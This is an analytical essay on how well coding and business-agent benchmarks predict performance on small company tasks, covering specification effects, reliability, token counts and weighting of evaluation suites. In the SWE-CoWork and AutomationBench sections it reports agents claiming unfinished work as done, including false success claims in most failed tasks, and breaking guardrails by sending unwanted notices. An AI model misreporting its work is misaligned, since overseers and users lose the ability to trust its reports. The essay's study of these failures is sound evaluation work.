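MiMo V2.5 Pro rose from fourth to second in the ranking, passing Qwen3.7 Plus and DeepSeek V4 Flash, while the other four models kept their places. The rank correlation between the two columns is 0.89. Kim and colleagues report a statistically significant shift of 3.7 points between MiMo V2.5 Pro and Qwen3.7 Plus, but the scores in their table imply only 1.5. They also argue that the original scores would have steered buyers towards the more expensive Qwen model. But MiMo was only one point behind on the original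 requests and cost little more than a third as much, so a buyer who compared prices could have made the right choice from either set of scores.

#### Which details help

Kim and colleagues next removed the types of information one at a time, using four of the models. Removing the desired behaviour from a bug report that also described the problem lowered the resolve rate by 7.1 to 8.9 points, or 8.0 on average. Removing the reproduction steps, the environment and the miscellaneous information had lowered it by only 1.8 points in total. Rewriting a formal request in a casual style, without removing any information, had no consistent effect.

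For new features, stating the motivation added 3.4 points on average, though the gain was statistically significant for only one of the four models. Only about 5% of real requests included the desired behaviour or the motivation. Adding one sentence about what should happen instead of the bug is therefore likely to help a developer more than adding a page about the operating system.

The study didn't include the strongest models, so these results may not hold for them. A better model might work out the desired behaviour from the surrounding code, or it might lose just as much because the code doesn't show what that behaviour should be. In real use, the developer can also reply to a bad first attempt, which the experiment didn't allow, so the 6.4-point loss is best read as a loss on the first try.

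The study shows that the typical chat request isn't a well-specified ticket. Such tickets are common where people write up work for someone else to pick up, or where a planning agent divides a project into jobs for other agents. Whoever does the job may not be able to ask questions, so the writer has good reason to specify the result. In a chat, a developer can type "can export do json?" and sort out the schema later. All 718 requests come from chats, so they can't show what share of agents' work arrives as tickets.

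A company should therefore check whether its tickets routinely state the desired behaviour. If they do, the original SWE-bench requests are the better match, and RealSWE scores would understate what the company's agents can do.

### How much a prompt should specify

Benchmark makers who write detailed prompts do so mainly to be fair. If the --json ticket came without its schema, an agent's score would depend partly on luck. A detailed prompt also makes a failure easier to interpret, since the agent had clear instructions and didn't follow them.

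The objection to well-specified tickets is that listing every requirement leaves the agent little to work out. Suppose the export command writes customer accounts to a JSON file. A careful developer would leave out the password data without being asked. If the ticket states this requirement, nearly every agent will follow it, and the test can't separate careful models from careless ones. If the ticket omits the requirement but a test checks for it, an agent can fail after following its instructions exactly.

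I think the two sides often have different omissions in mind. A ticket that doesn't say whether dates should be text or numbers tests guessing if nothing in the project settles the question. Leaving out an instruction not to export passwords tests judgement, because any competent developer knows not to. Details that the agent can look up, such as how the project names its other flags, fall in between. A benchmark can fairly omit what the agent can look up or should already know, provided its makers check that the answer is in the code or is common professional knowledge.

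RealSWE doesn't separate poor judgement from sensible choices that differ from the original developer's. When Kim and colleagues removed the description of the desired behaviour from the requests, they kept the same tests, so an agent could lose marks for either. The eight-point effect combines both. Giving the same sparse requests to experienced developers would help to separate them, because a detail that the developers also miss probably has to be guessed.

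Some researchers object when a bug report suggests a fix, which they call a "solution leak". Brand and Denain disagree, because many open-source projects ask for suggested fixes in their bug report forms. Their view seems right for a company whose senior engineers usually name the function to change in their tickets, since a test without that hint would be harder than the job.

The evidence is mixed on whether detailed prompts hide differences between models. In RealSWE, sparse requests narrowed the gap between the best and worst models from 19.8 to 15.8 points. They widened the gap among the four models with the closest scores from 1.7 to 3.3 points, but differences that small are hard to distinguish from chance on 381 tasks. The study gives no general reason to expect vague prompts to separate models better.

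A possible compromise is to start with a brief request and let the agent ask questions. *SWE-DIVE* (2026) uses simulated users with different habits, who talk to the agent over several turns. In a preliminary trial on 11 tasks, agents broke existing features more often when the user left the requirements open or changed them along the way. This setup resembles a chat more than a ticket from a queue. It also adds a source of error, since a simulated user who volunteers too much or too little can change the agent's score.

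### When colleagues hold the requirements

SWE-CoWork takes this idea much further. Its 101 assignments come from 101 real projects in 11 programming languages. According to Cornelißen's *Coding-Agenten scheitern an Rückfragen im Team* (2026), the agent receives a handoff of about 200 words and joins a simulated company with 26 colleagues, a project board, documents and old chats. On average, six colleagues hold requirements that the agent needs. The agent has eight hours to find these requirements, resolve contradictions, write and test the code, and leave a handover note. An assignment counts as complete only if every relevant test passes.

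Eleven models attempted the assignments. The two leaders were far ahead of the rest, but even they rarely finished:

| Model | Tests of new behaviour passed | Assignments completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.9% | 8 of 101 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 63.8% | 7 of 101 |
| Seed Evolving | 39.1% | 1 of 101 |

The most useful result for the dispute over specification comes from a second run, in which GPT-6 Astra and Seed Evolving received all the requirements at the start. Both models' test pass rates rose by about 16 percentage points. GPT-6 Astra's reached nearly 79%, but it still completed eight assignments, the same number as before. Finding the requirements was therefore part of the difficulty, but removing that step wasn't enough to get more of these jobs finished.

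The gap between the stronger and weaker models also stayed at about 24 points with a full specification, possibly because the jobs were so large that meeting a known list of requirements was still hard. On a 40-line change, the same detail might bring both models close to 100%.

In tracing Claude Opus 5.5's failures, Xuan found that it sent 93% of its first questions to the colleague responsible but obtained only 64% of the requirements that colleagues held. According to Cornelißen, it never followed up in 153 of the 450 cases where a colleague asked it to wait. Of the 826 requirements it reported as finished, 255 failed their tests.

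Of the failed tests that the researchers could link to a requirement, more than half concerned one that the agent already knew about. These failures have more to do with the number of requirements to track than with vague instructions. An agent with an independent 95% chance of meeting each requirement would complete 86% of jobs with three requirements but only 21% of jobs with thirty. The --json ticket has about three requirements, so a model that forgets some on a 3,000-line assignment may have no trouble with it.

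The simulated colleagues were a language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, and nobody has checked whether human colleagues would answer the same way. A company that gives its agents complete tickets can learn little from the part of the score that depends on asking questions. The run with full requirements is more relevant to such a company, as is how often an agent reports unfinished work as done, which could happen on a job of any size.

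### Whether success on hard tasks guarantees success on easy ones

A model that can make a 668-line change can probably make 40-line changes on average, but it is less safe to assume that it will succeed on every attempt. A company with thousands of tickets has to deal with the failures. The case for using only hard benchmarks assumes that success on large changes means success on small ones.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested reliability on questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture, putting a list in order or following a formatting rule. The 544 questions form 136 families, each with an original question and three variants that change names, order or layout but need the same skill. Each of 18 models answered every question six times.

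Their main measure is stricter than the usual share of correct answers. The usual score, pass@1, is the chance that one attempt succeeds. For pass^4, four attempts at the same question must all succeed. With c correct answers out of six, it is the share of possible sets of four that contain no mistake:

pass^4 = (ways to choose 4 from c) ÷ (ways to choose 4 from 6)

This gives 15 ÷ 15 = 100% for six correct answers, but only 5 ÷ 15 = 33% for five. The family score is the product of the four questions' values. A model that makes one mistake in a family's 24 answers therefore has a pass@1 of 96% and a family score of 33%.

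The five best models scored 96% to 98% on one try, but their family scores averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. By this measure, they fail to answer an easy family of questions consistently about one time in seven.

However, the family score requires 16 correct answers in a row, so some of the drop is arithmetic. If each answer independently had a 97% chance of being right, the family score would be only 61%. The models scored much higher because their mistakes clustered on particular questions. On average across the 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model got wrong on all six tries, and the other half from questions it sometimes got right. Running the agent again would help only with the questions it sometimes got right.

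The models also rank differently here than on a headline index. Claude Opus 5.5, which led the Artificial Analysis index in October, came twelfth of 18 with a family score of 63.0%. GPT-6 Astra, which ranked below it on that index, scored 83.4%. The smaller Claude Sonnet 5.5 also scored slightly higher than Opus. Refusals explain part of Opus's low score, since it declined to answer 1.6% of the time, but counting its refusals and other non-answers as correct would raise its score only to 67.4%.

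These results are evidence against any guarantee, but they are much weaker evidence of how often an agent will fail on a ticket. Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one of their trial models got it wrong, so the exam is a collection of likely weak spots. About 73% of the wrong answers were errors in reading an image, which most coding tickets don't require. On the families without images, the nine best models scored between 83% and 97%. Individual human testers also made mistakes, answering 90.8% of the original questions correctly.

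The models also had no tools and only one chance to respond. An agent working on the --json ticket can check its output against the schema and correct any errors. That should remove many careless mistakes, although it won't help with a requirement the agent doesn't test.

The same problem appears in work with tools. *CoworkerBench* (2026) gives agents 100 simulated days of office work, each with colleagues, messages and unexpected events. The best agent succeeded at least once in three tries on 84% of the days, but succeeded in all three on only 50%. The tasks were hard even for professionals, who tried some of them without help and fully succeeded on few.

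CoworkerBench also has evidence in favour of headline scores. Across nine models, the success rate on one try had a correlation of 0.93 with the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index ranked the agents well, but it did not show that the best of them would be so inconsistent. It was also a poor guide to how well agents keep confidences, with a correlation of 0.30 across 15 models, so an employer would want to test that skill separately.

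### The missing evidence on small tickets

None of these studies directly shows how today's best models compare on tickets like the --json one, because none tests several current models repeatedly on a large set of new, small, well-specified tickets. SWE-bench Verified has the right kind of task, but models may have memorized the answers. RealSWE includes small tasks and repeated runs, but no leading models. ExpertCrowd-SWE has leading models and five runs of each task, but Pigott selected the tasks for difficulty, and on 80 of the 100, no model earned full marks in all five runs.

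Some indirect evidence suggests that leading and cheaper models would be hard to tell apart on these tickets. On SvelteBench, one developer's leaderboard of small tasks for a web framework, 31 of the 246 entries score 100%, including the open-weight model Gemma 4 31B. Claude Opus 5.5 scores 93.3%. This is consistent with the idea that a leading model can fail tasks that a cheaper one completes, but writing a small component from scratch is a different job from changing an existing project.

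In June 2026, a US export control directive cut off access to Claude Fable 5 for 19 days. Most of its users switched to Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 10.8 points lower on SWE-bench Pro. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) tracked the pull requests of 297 of these users on real projects. (A pull request is a proposed code change, which someone then merges into the project or rejects.) To account for other changes during those weeks, the study compared these users with 8,908 developers who used Opus 4.8 and never Fable 5.

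Access to the higher-scoring model raised the share of pull requests merged within a week by 1.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval −1.4 to +4.3). Hua also looked at developers who moved to a newer model during 2026. Across five such upgrades, the merge rate changed by −0.9 points (interval −1.9 to +0.2). In each upgrade where both models had a SWE-bench Pro score, the newer model had scored at least five points higher.

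One explanation is that both models were good enough for most of the work, so a lead on harder tasks made little difference. But merging is a weak test of quality here. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, the people who opened them merged 95% themselves, usually without anyone else's approval. The merge rate was already 94.5% before the upgrades, so a better model had little room to raise it.

Automated checks can catch problems that a hurried author might let through, but they also showed no clear improvement. After the upgrades, the share of pull requests with a failed check rose by 0.3 points, with an interval from −1.4 to +2.0. This makes it harder to argue that developers simply missed large gains. Still, better models may have produced cleaner code that passed the same checks, or saved developers time before they opened the pull request.

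Hua's results combine small and large changes, so they don't show separate results for short tickets. A direct test would use tickets that no model has seen, run each one several times, and report success rates separately by ticket size and by how much the ticket specifies. If some models repeatedly failed the same few small tickets, a company could learn more from those tickets than from another hard benchmark.

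## Agent tasks that use fewer than 100,000 tokens

A job can be small in tokens as well as in lines of code, but "under 100,000 tokens" has three possible meanings:

- The largest context is the most text the model has in front of it at any one step. It determines whether the job fits in the model's context window, which is the most text the model can accept.
- The total tokens processed are everything the model reads and writes over the whole job. The harness sends the conversation so far at every step, so most of the text counts many times.
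- The tokens written are only what the model produces, including its reasoning.

Suppose an agent starts with 10,000 tokens of instructions and files, and each of its 40 steps adds 2,000 more, of which the model writes 250 and the rest is tool output. The context grows to 10,000 + 40 × 2,000 = 90,000 tokens. The model reads the whole context at each step, from 10,000 tokens at the first step to 88,000 at the last, for an average of 49,000. Over the task, it reads 40 × 49,000 = 1.96 million tokens and writes 40 × 250 = 10,000.

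This agent would have to finish in six steps to keep its total below 100,000 tokens. If only the tokens it writes count, it could take almost 400 steps.

*Abnormal usage spike* (2026), a thread on the support forum of the coding assistant Cursor, describes a user who asked an agent to revise about 15 chapters of a book and reported a bug after finding a usage record of 52.6 million tokens. Cursor replied that the count was right. The agent had made 435 tool calls, and each one sent at least 120,000 tokens of context. Cursor agreed that 435 calls were far too many for the job.

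Rereading is cheaper than those totals suggest, because providers cache recently processed text and charge about a tenth of the usual price to read it again. Gergely's *The Pulse* lists Claude Opus 4.7 at $5 per million tokens read and $25 per million written. At those prices, the 40-step job costs $1.63: $0.44 for 88,000 tokens of new text, $0.94 for 1.87 million cached tokens and $0.25 for writing. This excludes the surcharge that some providers add for storing text in the cache. Without a cache, the job would cost about $10.

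Epoch AI limits its SWE-bench Verified runs to two million uncached tokens, which excludes text the model rereads from cache. By that count, the 40-step job uses 98,000 tokens, with 88,000 read and 10,000 written.

### Tokens and steps in benchmark runs

Published token counts are hard to compare because benchmark makers don't all count the same thing. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Code vs. Codex* gives total tokens for its Coding Agent Index, including cached text. The June 2026 DeepSWE leaderboard, reproduced in *DeepSWE Benchmark updated with GLM 5.2 and updated results for other models* (theanonymousone, 2026), counts only the tokens the model writes.

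Cursor has its own benchmark, CursorBench, made of ambiguous, multi-file requests from real Cursor sessions. Epoch AI describes the token figure only as usage, but it almost certainly counts just the tokens the model writes. One model averaged 5,206 tokens over 22 steps, which is too few to include the code it read. If that were its total usage, its cost of $0.98 per task would work out to $188 per million tokens. cozypet's *Five Charts Cursor Didn't Explain* also describes an earlier Cursor chart that plots scores against completion tokens, or tokens written.

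AutomationBench, the set of business workflows behind AutomationBench-AA, comes from Zapier, a company that connects business apps. *AutomationBench* (Shepard and Salimans, 2026) reports steps and costs but no token counts.

| Benchmark | Model and effort setting | Tokens per task | What they count | Steps | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding Agent Index 2.1 | Claude Fable 5.2, extra high | 9.75 million | Total processed | 95 | $15.47 |
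| Coding Agent Index 2.1 | GPT-6.2 Astra, max | 4.67 million | Total processed | 51 | $5.12 |
| Coding Agent Index 2.1 | GPT-6.2 Astra, low | 551,000 | Total processed | Not given | $0.70 |
| DeepSWE 1.1 | Claude Fable 5, max | 119,000 | Written | 88 | $21.63 |
| DeepSWE 1.1 | GPT-5.5, extra high | 46,000 | Written | 82 | $7.23 |
| CursorBench 4.1 | Gemini 4 Neon, extra high | 136,273 | Probably written | 73 | $10.67 |
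| CursorBench 4.1 | GPT-5.6 Sol, low | 5,206 | Probably written | 22 | $0.98 |
| AutomationBench | Claude Opus 4.7, max | Not given | | 13 | $1.80 |
| AutomationBench | Gemini 3.1 Pro, high | Not given | | 22 | $0.54 |

Tasks in the Coding Agent Index and DeepSWE take about the same number of steps, so the 80-fold gap between their token figures (9.75 million and 119,000) doesn't mean that the Index's tasks are 80 times as large.

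Nothing in the Coding Agent Index is close to 100,000 total tokens. The lowest average in the comparison is 551,000, for GPT-6.2 Astra at low effort. But an agent whose context grew as in the 40-step example would reach that total after about 19 steps, with fewer than 50,000 tokens in its context. A company that means largest context when it says "fewer than 100,000 tokens" should therefore not rule out a benchmark because of its high total.

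None of these sources reports the largest context reached in a run. Dividing total tokens by steps gives a rough average context per step, about 103,000 tokens for Claude Fable 5.2 and 92,000 for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. Since context grows during a run, the longer runs probably ended well above 100,000 tokens. Long runs also contribute more steps to the average, so many of the tasks may have stayed below it.

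Most coding benchmarks would count as short if measured by tokens written. Five of the nine models on the DeepSWE leaderboard wrote fewer than 100,000 tokens per task, even though the average solution changes 668 lines. The same is true of 37 of the 53 entries on CursorBench. Claude Opus 4.7 also stayed under 100,000 on AutomationBench, because its cost of $1.80 per task covers at most 72,000 written tokens.

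The number of tokens a task uses also depends on the agent and its settings. On the same CursorBench tasks, Claude Fable 5.2 wrote about 40,000 tokens at low effort and 541,000 at maximum effort. Even with identical settings, the total can vary a lot. Capital & Compute, a technology and finance blog, cites Bai and colleagues' finding that runs of the same coding task differed by up to 30 times in total tokens. Evaluators should therefore measure several runs of a task before classifying it as short.

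### Tokens and steps in real use

The best public figures on real sessions come from *TraceLab*, by Zhu, Jacob and colleagues. It covers 4,265 Claude Code and Codex sessions, recorded between September 2025 and June 2026 during the daily work of 43 developers, including the researchers.

The median session had one request and about 16 steps, and it would have cost $0.61 at list prices. But a few very long sessions contain most of the steps, and one session in a hundred had more than 1,100 steps. This is why the median step read about 119,000 tokens of earlier context. It also took in 875 new tokens and wrote 214.

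Context grew by 1,700 to 1,800 tokens at a typical step, close to the 2,000 in the worked example. At that rate, a 16-step session that began with 10,000 tokens would end below 40,000. In more than half of the sessions, the context probably stayed under 100,000 tokens throughout, although more than half of all steps had a context above that. An evaluator who samples steps from a log will therefore see more long work than one who samples sessions.

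Long sessions also raise the averages substantially. Sessions averaged about 12.9 million tokens processed and 44,000 written. The average cost was $9.70, 16 times the median.

Cursor's figures show a similar split between reading and writing. According to Gergely, output makes up 0.6% of the tokens its users' agents process, and cached text makes up 90%. At that ratio, an agent processes nearly 17 million tokens in order to write 100,000, and it writes 600 in a job that processes 100,000 in total. Cursor (2026) also reports that the most engaged 10% of its users consume nearly two thirds of all tokens, so a company that plans from average consumption is planning mostly for those users.

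Some agent tasks use fewer than 100,000 tokens in total. In *Ten days of measuring agent runs*, one Cursor user describes a run in an empty chat that read about 28,000 tokens of new text and reread 45,000. Total tokens are a weak guide to price. In the same small log, a run of 158,434 tokens cost $0.15, while one of 112,143 cost $0.22 because more of its text was new.

Most of these figures come from developers who make several requests in one conversation. An agent that takes tickets from a queue usually starts each ticket with a fresh context, so its jobs should look more like the single-request sessions.

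### How errors accumulate over long runs

Suppose one agent gets each step right 99% of the time and another 99.5%. If a job fails whenever any step fails, and errors on different steps are independent, the chance of finishing n steps is the per-step rate multiplied by itself n times:

| Steps | 99% per step | 99.5% per step | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95% | 98% | 2 points |
| 20 | 82% | 90% | 9 points |
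| 138 | 25% | 50% | 25 points |
| 200 | 13% | 37% | 23 points |

The difference between these two agents is largest at about 138 steps, so a benchmark would separate them best with jobs of that length. A company whose jobs take five steps would see a difference of about two points, and might reasonably prefer the less reliable agent if it were much cheaper.

At 20 steps the choice is less obvious. The first agent fails 18% of jobs and the second 10%, so a company with 1,000 jobs a month would have about 87 more failures with the first. Long tests exaggerate the difference in success rates, but the less reliable agent still fails nearly twice as often on short jobs, and whether that matters depends on how serious the failures are.

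The assumption of independent errors doesn't fit real agents very well. An agent that runs the tests can find and fix a mistake from ten steps earlier, which makes long jobs more likely to succeed than the formula predicts. A wrong guess at the start can also spoil every later step, which has the opposite effect.

On CursorBench, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 53.4% at low effort, averaging 34 steps, and 61.3% at maximum effort, averaging 295 steps. The formula assumes that every step carries the same independent risk, so the low-effort result would imply a success rate below 1% for a 295-step run. Many of the extra steps must have been checks or second attempts, which reduce the risk of failure. The formula makes more sense for the steps a job requires than for all the steps an agent takes.

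Results tend to get worse as the required sequence gets longer. *GuardianAgentBench* tested six models on 580 scenarios and found that performance fell steadily as the number of sequential turns rose, and less steeply as the agent had more tools to choose from. Scenarios with more turns may be harder in other ways, so this doesn't prove that accumulated errors are the cause.

### Long contexts and compressed history

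Long runs also test how well a model uses a large amount of text, which a short job may never require. *Evaluating Long Context (Reasoning) Ability*, by nrehiew, measures this with a benchmark called LongCodeEdit. Each long prompt contains many Python functions and their tests, and the model has to find and repair the one function with subtle bugs planted in it.

Each model's effective context is the longest prompt at which its performance stayed high and stable, up to the test's limit of 128,000 tokens:

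| Model | Effective context |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | 128,000, the most the test allowed |
| Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen 3 Max | 64,000 to 128,000 |
| Grok 4 Fast and DeepSeek Chat v3.1 | 32,000 to 64,000 |
| Grok 4 | 16,000 to 32,000 |
| Kimi K2 and GLM 4.5 | Under 32,000 |

Grok 4 Fast had an advertised context window of two million tokens. Several of these models did poorly on jobs with 90,000 tokens of context but did fine on jobs with 15,000. A test at 90,000 tokens would have shown large differences between models that mattered little at 15,000.

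In a harder version without the tests, models scored only 60% to 70% even at 8,000 tokens, mainly because they picked the wrong function.

The models in the table are all from 2025, and newer ones handle long contexts better. SWE-rebench, a coding benchmark, removed its 80-step limit in February 2026 because new models worked well with large contexts and no longer got stuck in loops. The ranking is out of date, but an evaluator can repeat the experiment cheaply by giving a current model the same small job with more and more irrelevant files in its context.

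When a job outgrows the context window, many harnesses replace the earlier conversation with a summary, which is called compaction. If the --json ticket were part of a very long session, the summary might record that the output must match a schema but leave out the schema itself. The agent would then have to look it up again or guess.

Zhu and colleagues found at least one compaction in 9.7% of sessions, and those sessions averaged 3.7. Compaction occurred in 18.4% of Codex sessions but only 4.5% of Claude Code sessions, which fits Codex's smaller context window. Most compactions happened in the middle of a request. A score on very long jobs therefore partly measures how well the harness summarizes earlier context when the window fills, which doesn't affect jobs that never fill it.

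Benchmarks can also penalise a small context window directly. Epoch AI notes that DeepSWE counts a run as a failure if it exceeds the context window. A model could lose points this way and still handle 40-line changes well.

### Speed, cost and overthinking

On short jobs that most candidates can do, a company has more reason to care about speed and price. Artificial Analysis publishes the time and cost of each task in the Coding Agent Index, but neither affects the index score, apart from a zero for attempts that exceed the time limit:

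| Model and effort setting | Index score | Cost per task | Time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, medium | 49 | $1.20 | 12 minutes |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, high | 52 | $2.37 | 16 minutes |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, max | 53 | $5.12 | 25 minutes |
| Claude Fable 5.2, high | 58 | $7.51 | 31 minutes |
| Claude Fable 5.2, max | 56 | $44.22 | 2.2 hours |

Raising GPT-6.2 Astra from medium to maximum effort quadruples its cost and adds four points to its score. The extra spending is wasted on tickets that both settings complete. Claude Fable 5.2 cost six times as much at maximum effort as at high effort and scored two points lower, perhaps because some attempts ran out of time, though a difference that small may be noise.

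Headline rankings usually show a model's best score, which often comes from its most expensive setting. A company with short jobs would benefit from checking the scores at cheaper settings too, since it may run the model at medium effort.

Some short jobs still need many correct actions. Artificial Analysis (2026) describes an office task in which Claude Opus 4.8 took four turns and made 12 tool calls. The model had to resolve two incidents, create a folder with exactly four files and give the auditors access. The task had five checks, and failing any one meant a score of zero. Models passed most of the individual checks on this benchmark but completed only about half the tasks.

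### AutomationBench and the guardrail rule

AutomationBench tests whether an agent can complete a short business task without doing anything it shouldn't. The tasks come from six areas, including sales and finance, and run in simulated versions of 47 apps. The agent gets one instruction and can't ask questions. It has two tools, one to search for the available operations and one to carry them out. When the agent stops, a program checks the data in the apps, not what the agent wrote about its work.

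Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard* describes one task in which the agent must mark a newly closed deal with a customer called Meridian Corp as won and notify the right team. Three deals have nearly identical names. The Meridian deal is in euros, and the spreadsheet has an old exchange rate and a new one. The rules on whom to notify are in an email that the instruction doesn't quote. They require a message to the executive team, and another to the support team because Meridian's parent company has an urgent open case.

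The result depends on six checks. Three are objectives, which the agent has to make true. It must mark the right deal as won and send each of the two teams its message with the correct details. The other three are guardrails, which are true at the start and must stay true. A guardrail fails if the agent sends a notice to one of three other teams.

Zapier requires all six checks to pass. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes a different rule for AutomationBench-AA. A task scores zero if the agent breaks any guardrail, and otherwise it scores the share of objectives met:

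| What the agent does | Objectives met | Artificial Analysis' score | Zapier's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything correctly | 3 of 3 | 100% | Pass |
| Forgets the support team | 2 of 3 | 67% | Fail |
| Does everything, but also notifies the sales vice-president | 3 of 3 | 0% | Fail |

Artificial Analysis' rule makes sense for a company that can finish an incomplete job but can't take back a sent email. Zapier's rule suits a company that wants to leave the work entirely to the agent. A company whose agents only draft messages for a person to send could give partial credit in the last row too.

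The rule makes a large difference to the scores. Artificial Analysis' *AutomationBench-AA* gives the current leader, Gemini 4 Neon at extra high effort, 79.3%. The same model met 94% of objectives when violations didn't count. If both figures average over tasks in the same way, it broke a guardrail in roughly 15% to 21% of tasks. (Violations wiped out 14.7 points, so they must affect at least that share of tasks. And since no task scores above 100%, at least 79.3% of tasks must be free of them.)

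The gap was larger in July, when Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AutomationBench-AA* (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5 led with 48.6% although it met 73% of objectives. Violations ranged from 0.46 per task for Gemini 3.5 Flash to 1.26 for Qwen3.7 Plus. Counting violations alone would be misleading, because an agent that does nothing would commit none. The models with the fewest now include Gemma 3 12B, a small, older model that averages 0.00 per task.

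Zapier's stricter board from December has a different leader in different areas, counting each model at its best effort setting:

| Area | Leading model and setting | Tasks passed |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing | Gemini 4 Neon, extra high | 68% |
| Operations | Gemini 4 Neon, low, tied with Gemini 4 Carbon, high | 68% |
| Finance | Gemini 4 Neon, medium | 65% |
| Sales | Gemini 4 Neon, extra high | 59% |
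| Support | Gemini 4 Carbon, medium | 46% |
| Human resources | GPT-6.2 Astra, max | 43% |

Gemini 4 Neon did best on operations tasks at its lowest effort setting and on finance tasks at medium. Each area had roughly 100 tasks, so a few lucky results could explain this pattern. Even so, the results give a company no reason to pay for maximum effort on such tasks before testing the cheaper settings.

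Agents can also do too little. Shepard and Salimans found that models often stopped searching too soon after a general search failed to find the data, or dealt with only some of the emails on a list and then reported that they had finished. Claude Opus wrongly claimed success in 72% of the tasks it failed, GPT-5.4 in 84% and Gemini in 91%. Agents showed the same fault on SWE-CoWork's very large assignments, so keeping jobs short doesn't remove the need to check their reports.

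AutomationBench is still harder than many companies' short tasks. Zapier based it on customers' workflows that had led to complaints about its own agents, then made the easier tasks harder by adding misleading records and hidden rules. In April, Claude Opus 4.7 passed 9.9% of the tasks, while Claude Haiku 4.5 passed 1.5% at a tenth of the cost per task. But Haiku passed 97% of a separate set of simple workflows with explicit instructions, which doesn't count towards the benchmark score. A company with simple workflows would therefore have learned little from Opus's lead.

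The choice of tools also affects the results. When Shepard and Salimans gave each model only the tools that each task needed, Gemini 3.1 Pro's pass rate rose from 9.6% to 14.3% and Haiku's rose from 1.5% to 3.8%. An agent that does one kind of job usually needs only a few tools, so a company can give it only those and should test it with the same set.

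## Choosing and building a suite that covers the workload

No public benchmark tests an agent on a company's own tickets, with its own code and tools. A company that wants to cover its workload therefore has to assemble a suite, which it can do in five steps:

1. Divide the workload into groups of similar tasks.
2. Match each group to existing benchmarks, and note the groups that none of them covers.
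3. Give each group a weight, based on how often it comes up or how much a failure costs.
4. Fill the empty groups with private tasks.
5. Refresh the tasks and weights as the work changes.

In *AlphaEval*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 27 companies with AI products and found that about 70% left testing to developers as a side task. A quarter had no explicit criteria for a good result, and 63% had little confidence that a new model improved their product.

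### Dividing the workload into groups

Separating two kinds of task makes sense if different models are likely to do best on each, or if failures on one are much more serious than failures on the other. Each further split leaves fewer tasks per group. A suite of 100 tasks divided among the 16 request types from the JetBrains study would have about six of each.

Cursor has looked for differences between models in its users' everyday work. In *How Cursor Router chooses the right model for the task*, O'Keefe and Volkov explain that they built Router, which chooses a model for each request, from hundreds of thousands of live requests. They sorted the requests by area of the code, by task and by traits such as whether the change was visual. They judged each response by what the user did next, counting a move to a new task in the model's favour and a correction against it.

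No model was best at everything. Sol was strong at planning and understanding a codebase, Opus at database queries and performance work, and Fable at debugging and visual changes. Grok offered good value on routine work such as Git commands.

This is evidence from real use that models' strengths differ by kind of task. However, the post doesn't give the size of the differences, and Cursor sells a product that depends on them. The Router also requires only about 75% confidence that a model is really better at a category before using it there, so some of the apparent strengths may be due to chance.

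Model choice probably matters less for easy requests. Users reacted well to 96% of responses to the requests that Cursor's software rated easiest, compared with 71% for the hardest. A company could therefore group many kinds of easy request together. Harder requests need more careful sorting, and sorting them by size and specification often works better than using a label like "new feature".

### Matching the groups to benchmarks

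If a public benchmark fits a group, it is usually the best choice. Someone else has already built and checked the tasks, and the company may be able to use published scores instead of running every model itself. For code changes, the company can use the profile of Spread, Novelty and Centrality to compare its own changes with those in the benchmark.

Slinko and colleagues recommend labelling the benchmark's tasks with the same definitions as the users' requests. The company can then list the kinds of request that are common in its workload but rare in the benchmark, starting with the most common. If nobody can reliably check the answers to one of these kinds, they advise reporting the gap and leaving it open. Planning requests are an example, since two good engineers may write very different plans for the same feature. Adding planning tasks that nobody can grade would make the suite look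 more complete without showing which model plans better.

### Setting the weights

If the weights match how often each group comes up, the suite's score estimates the share of jobs that the agent will complete. A company can take these weights from its logs. When some failures are much worse than others, it makes more sense to weight each group by the harm its failures cause. A --json export that breaks its schema might waste ten minutes of a developer's time, while a wrong invoice might lose the company a customer.

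Lu and colleagues report a case in which average scores and the estimated value of the work favour different agents. They estimated the cost of hiring people for each of their 94 tasks, then multiplied each agent's scores by those costs. Claude Opus 4.6 running in Codex had a higher average score than Gemini 3 Pro running in Claude Code (53.5 against 50.8). But Gemini's work was worth slightly more ($89,000–133,000 against $86,000–129,000) because it did better on expensive finance and software tasks.

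The difference in value is only about 3%, so this reversal could easily be chance. The method also assumes that a report with half marks has half the value, when a client might refuse to pay for it at all. A company would do better to estimate what it would lose from a failure in time, refunds or repairs than to use the price of the whole job.

Frequency weights also push rare tasks out of the suite. If an agent deletes customer data once in every thousand jobs, a suite of 100 tasks will probably contain no deletions. Even if it contains one, a dangerous mistake on that task would lower the score by only one point. Slinko and colleagues recommend putting such tasks, for example destructive commands and security reviews, in separate stress tests with their own task counts and results.

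Once a company knows which groups lack tests, it can change the weights of public benchmarks, rework public tasks or build new tasks from its own records. Each option takes more effort than the one before.

### Reweighting public tests

Artificial Analysis already does this for six fields. According to Artificial Analysis' *Capability Indexes Methodology*, each index weights a set of capabilities by how often they appear in that field's real tasks, using categories like those in the US government's occupational database. The weights for three of the fields differ a lot from those in the general Intelligence Index:

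| Benchmark | General index | Strategy & Ops | Finance & Accounting | Legal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase (long office projects) | 15% | 30% | 30% | 25% |
| AutomationBench-AA (workflows in business apps) | 5% | 35% | 10% | 5% |
| AA-Omniscience (factual questions) | 15% | 30% | 40% | 45% |
| HLE-Diamond (exam questions) | 10% | 0% | 15% | 15% |
| GDP.pdf (long documents) | 5% | 5% | 5% | 10% |
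| Coding, terminal and physics tests | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

AutomationBench-AA has seven times as much weight in the Strategy & Ops index as in the general index, so the Strategy & Ops index is the better starting point for a company whose agents update customer records and send notices.

Any company can copy the published scores into a spreadsheet and apply its own weights in an afternoon. It can also check whether other reasonable weights change the ranking of the models. If the same model wins every time, the choice of model doesn't depend on the exact weights.

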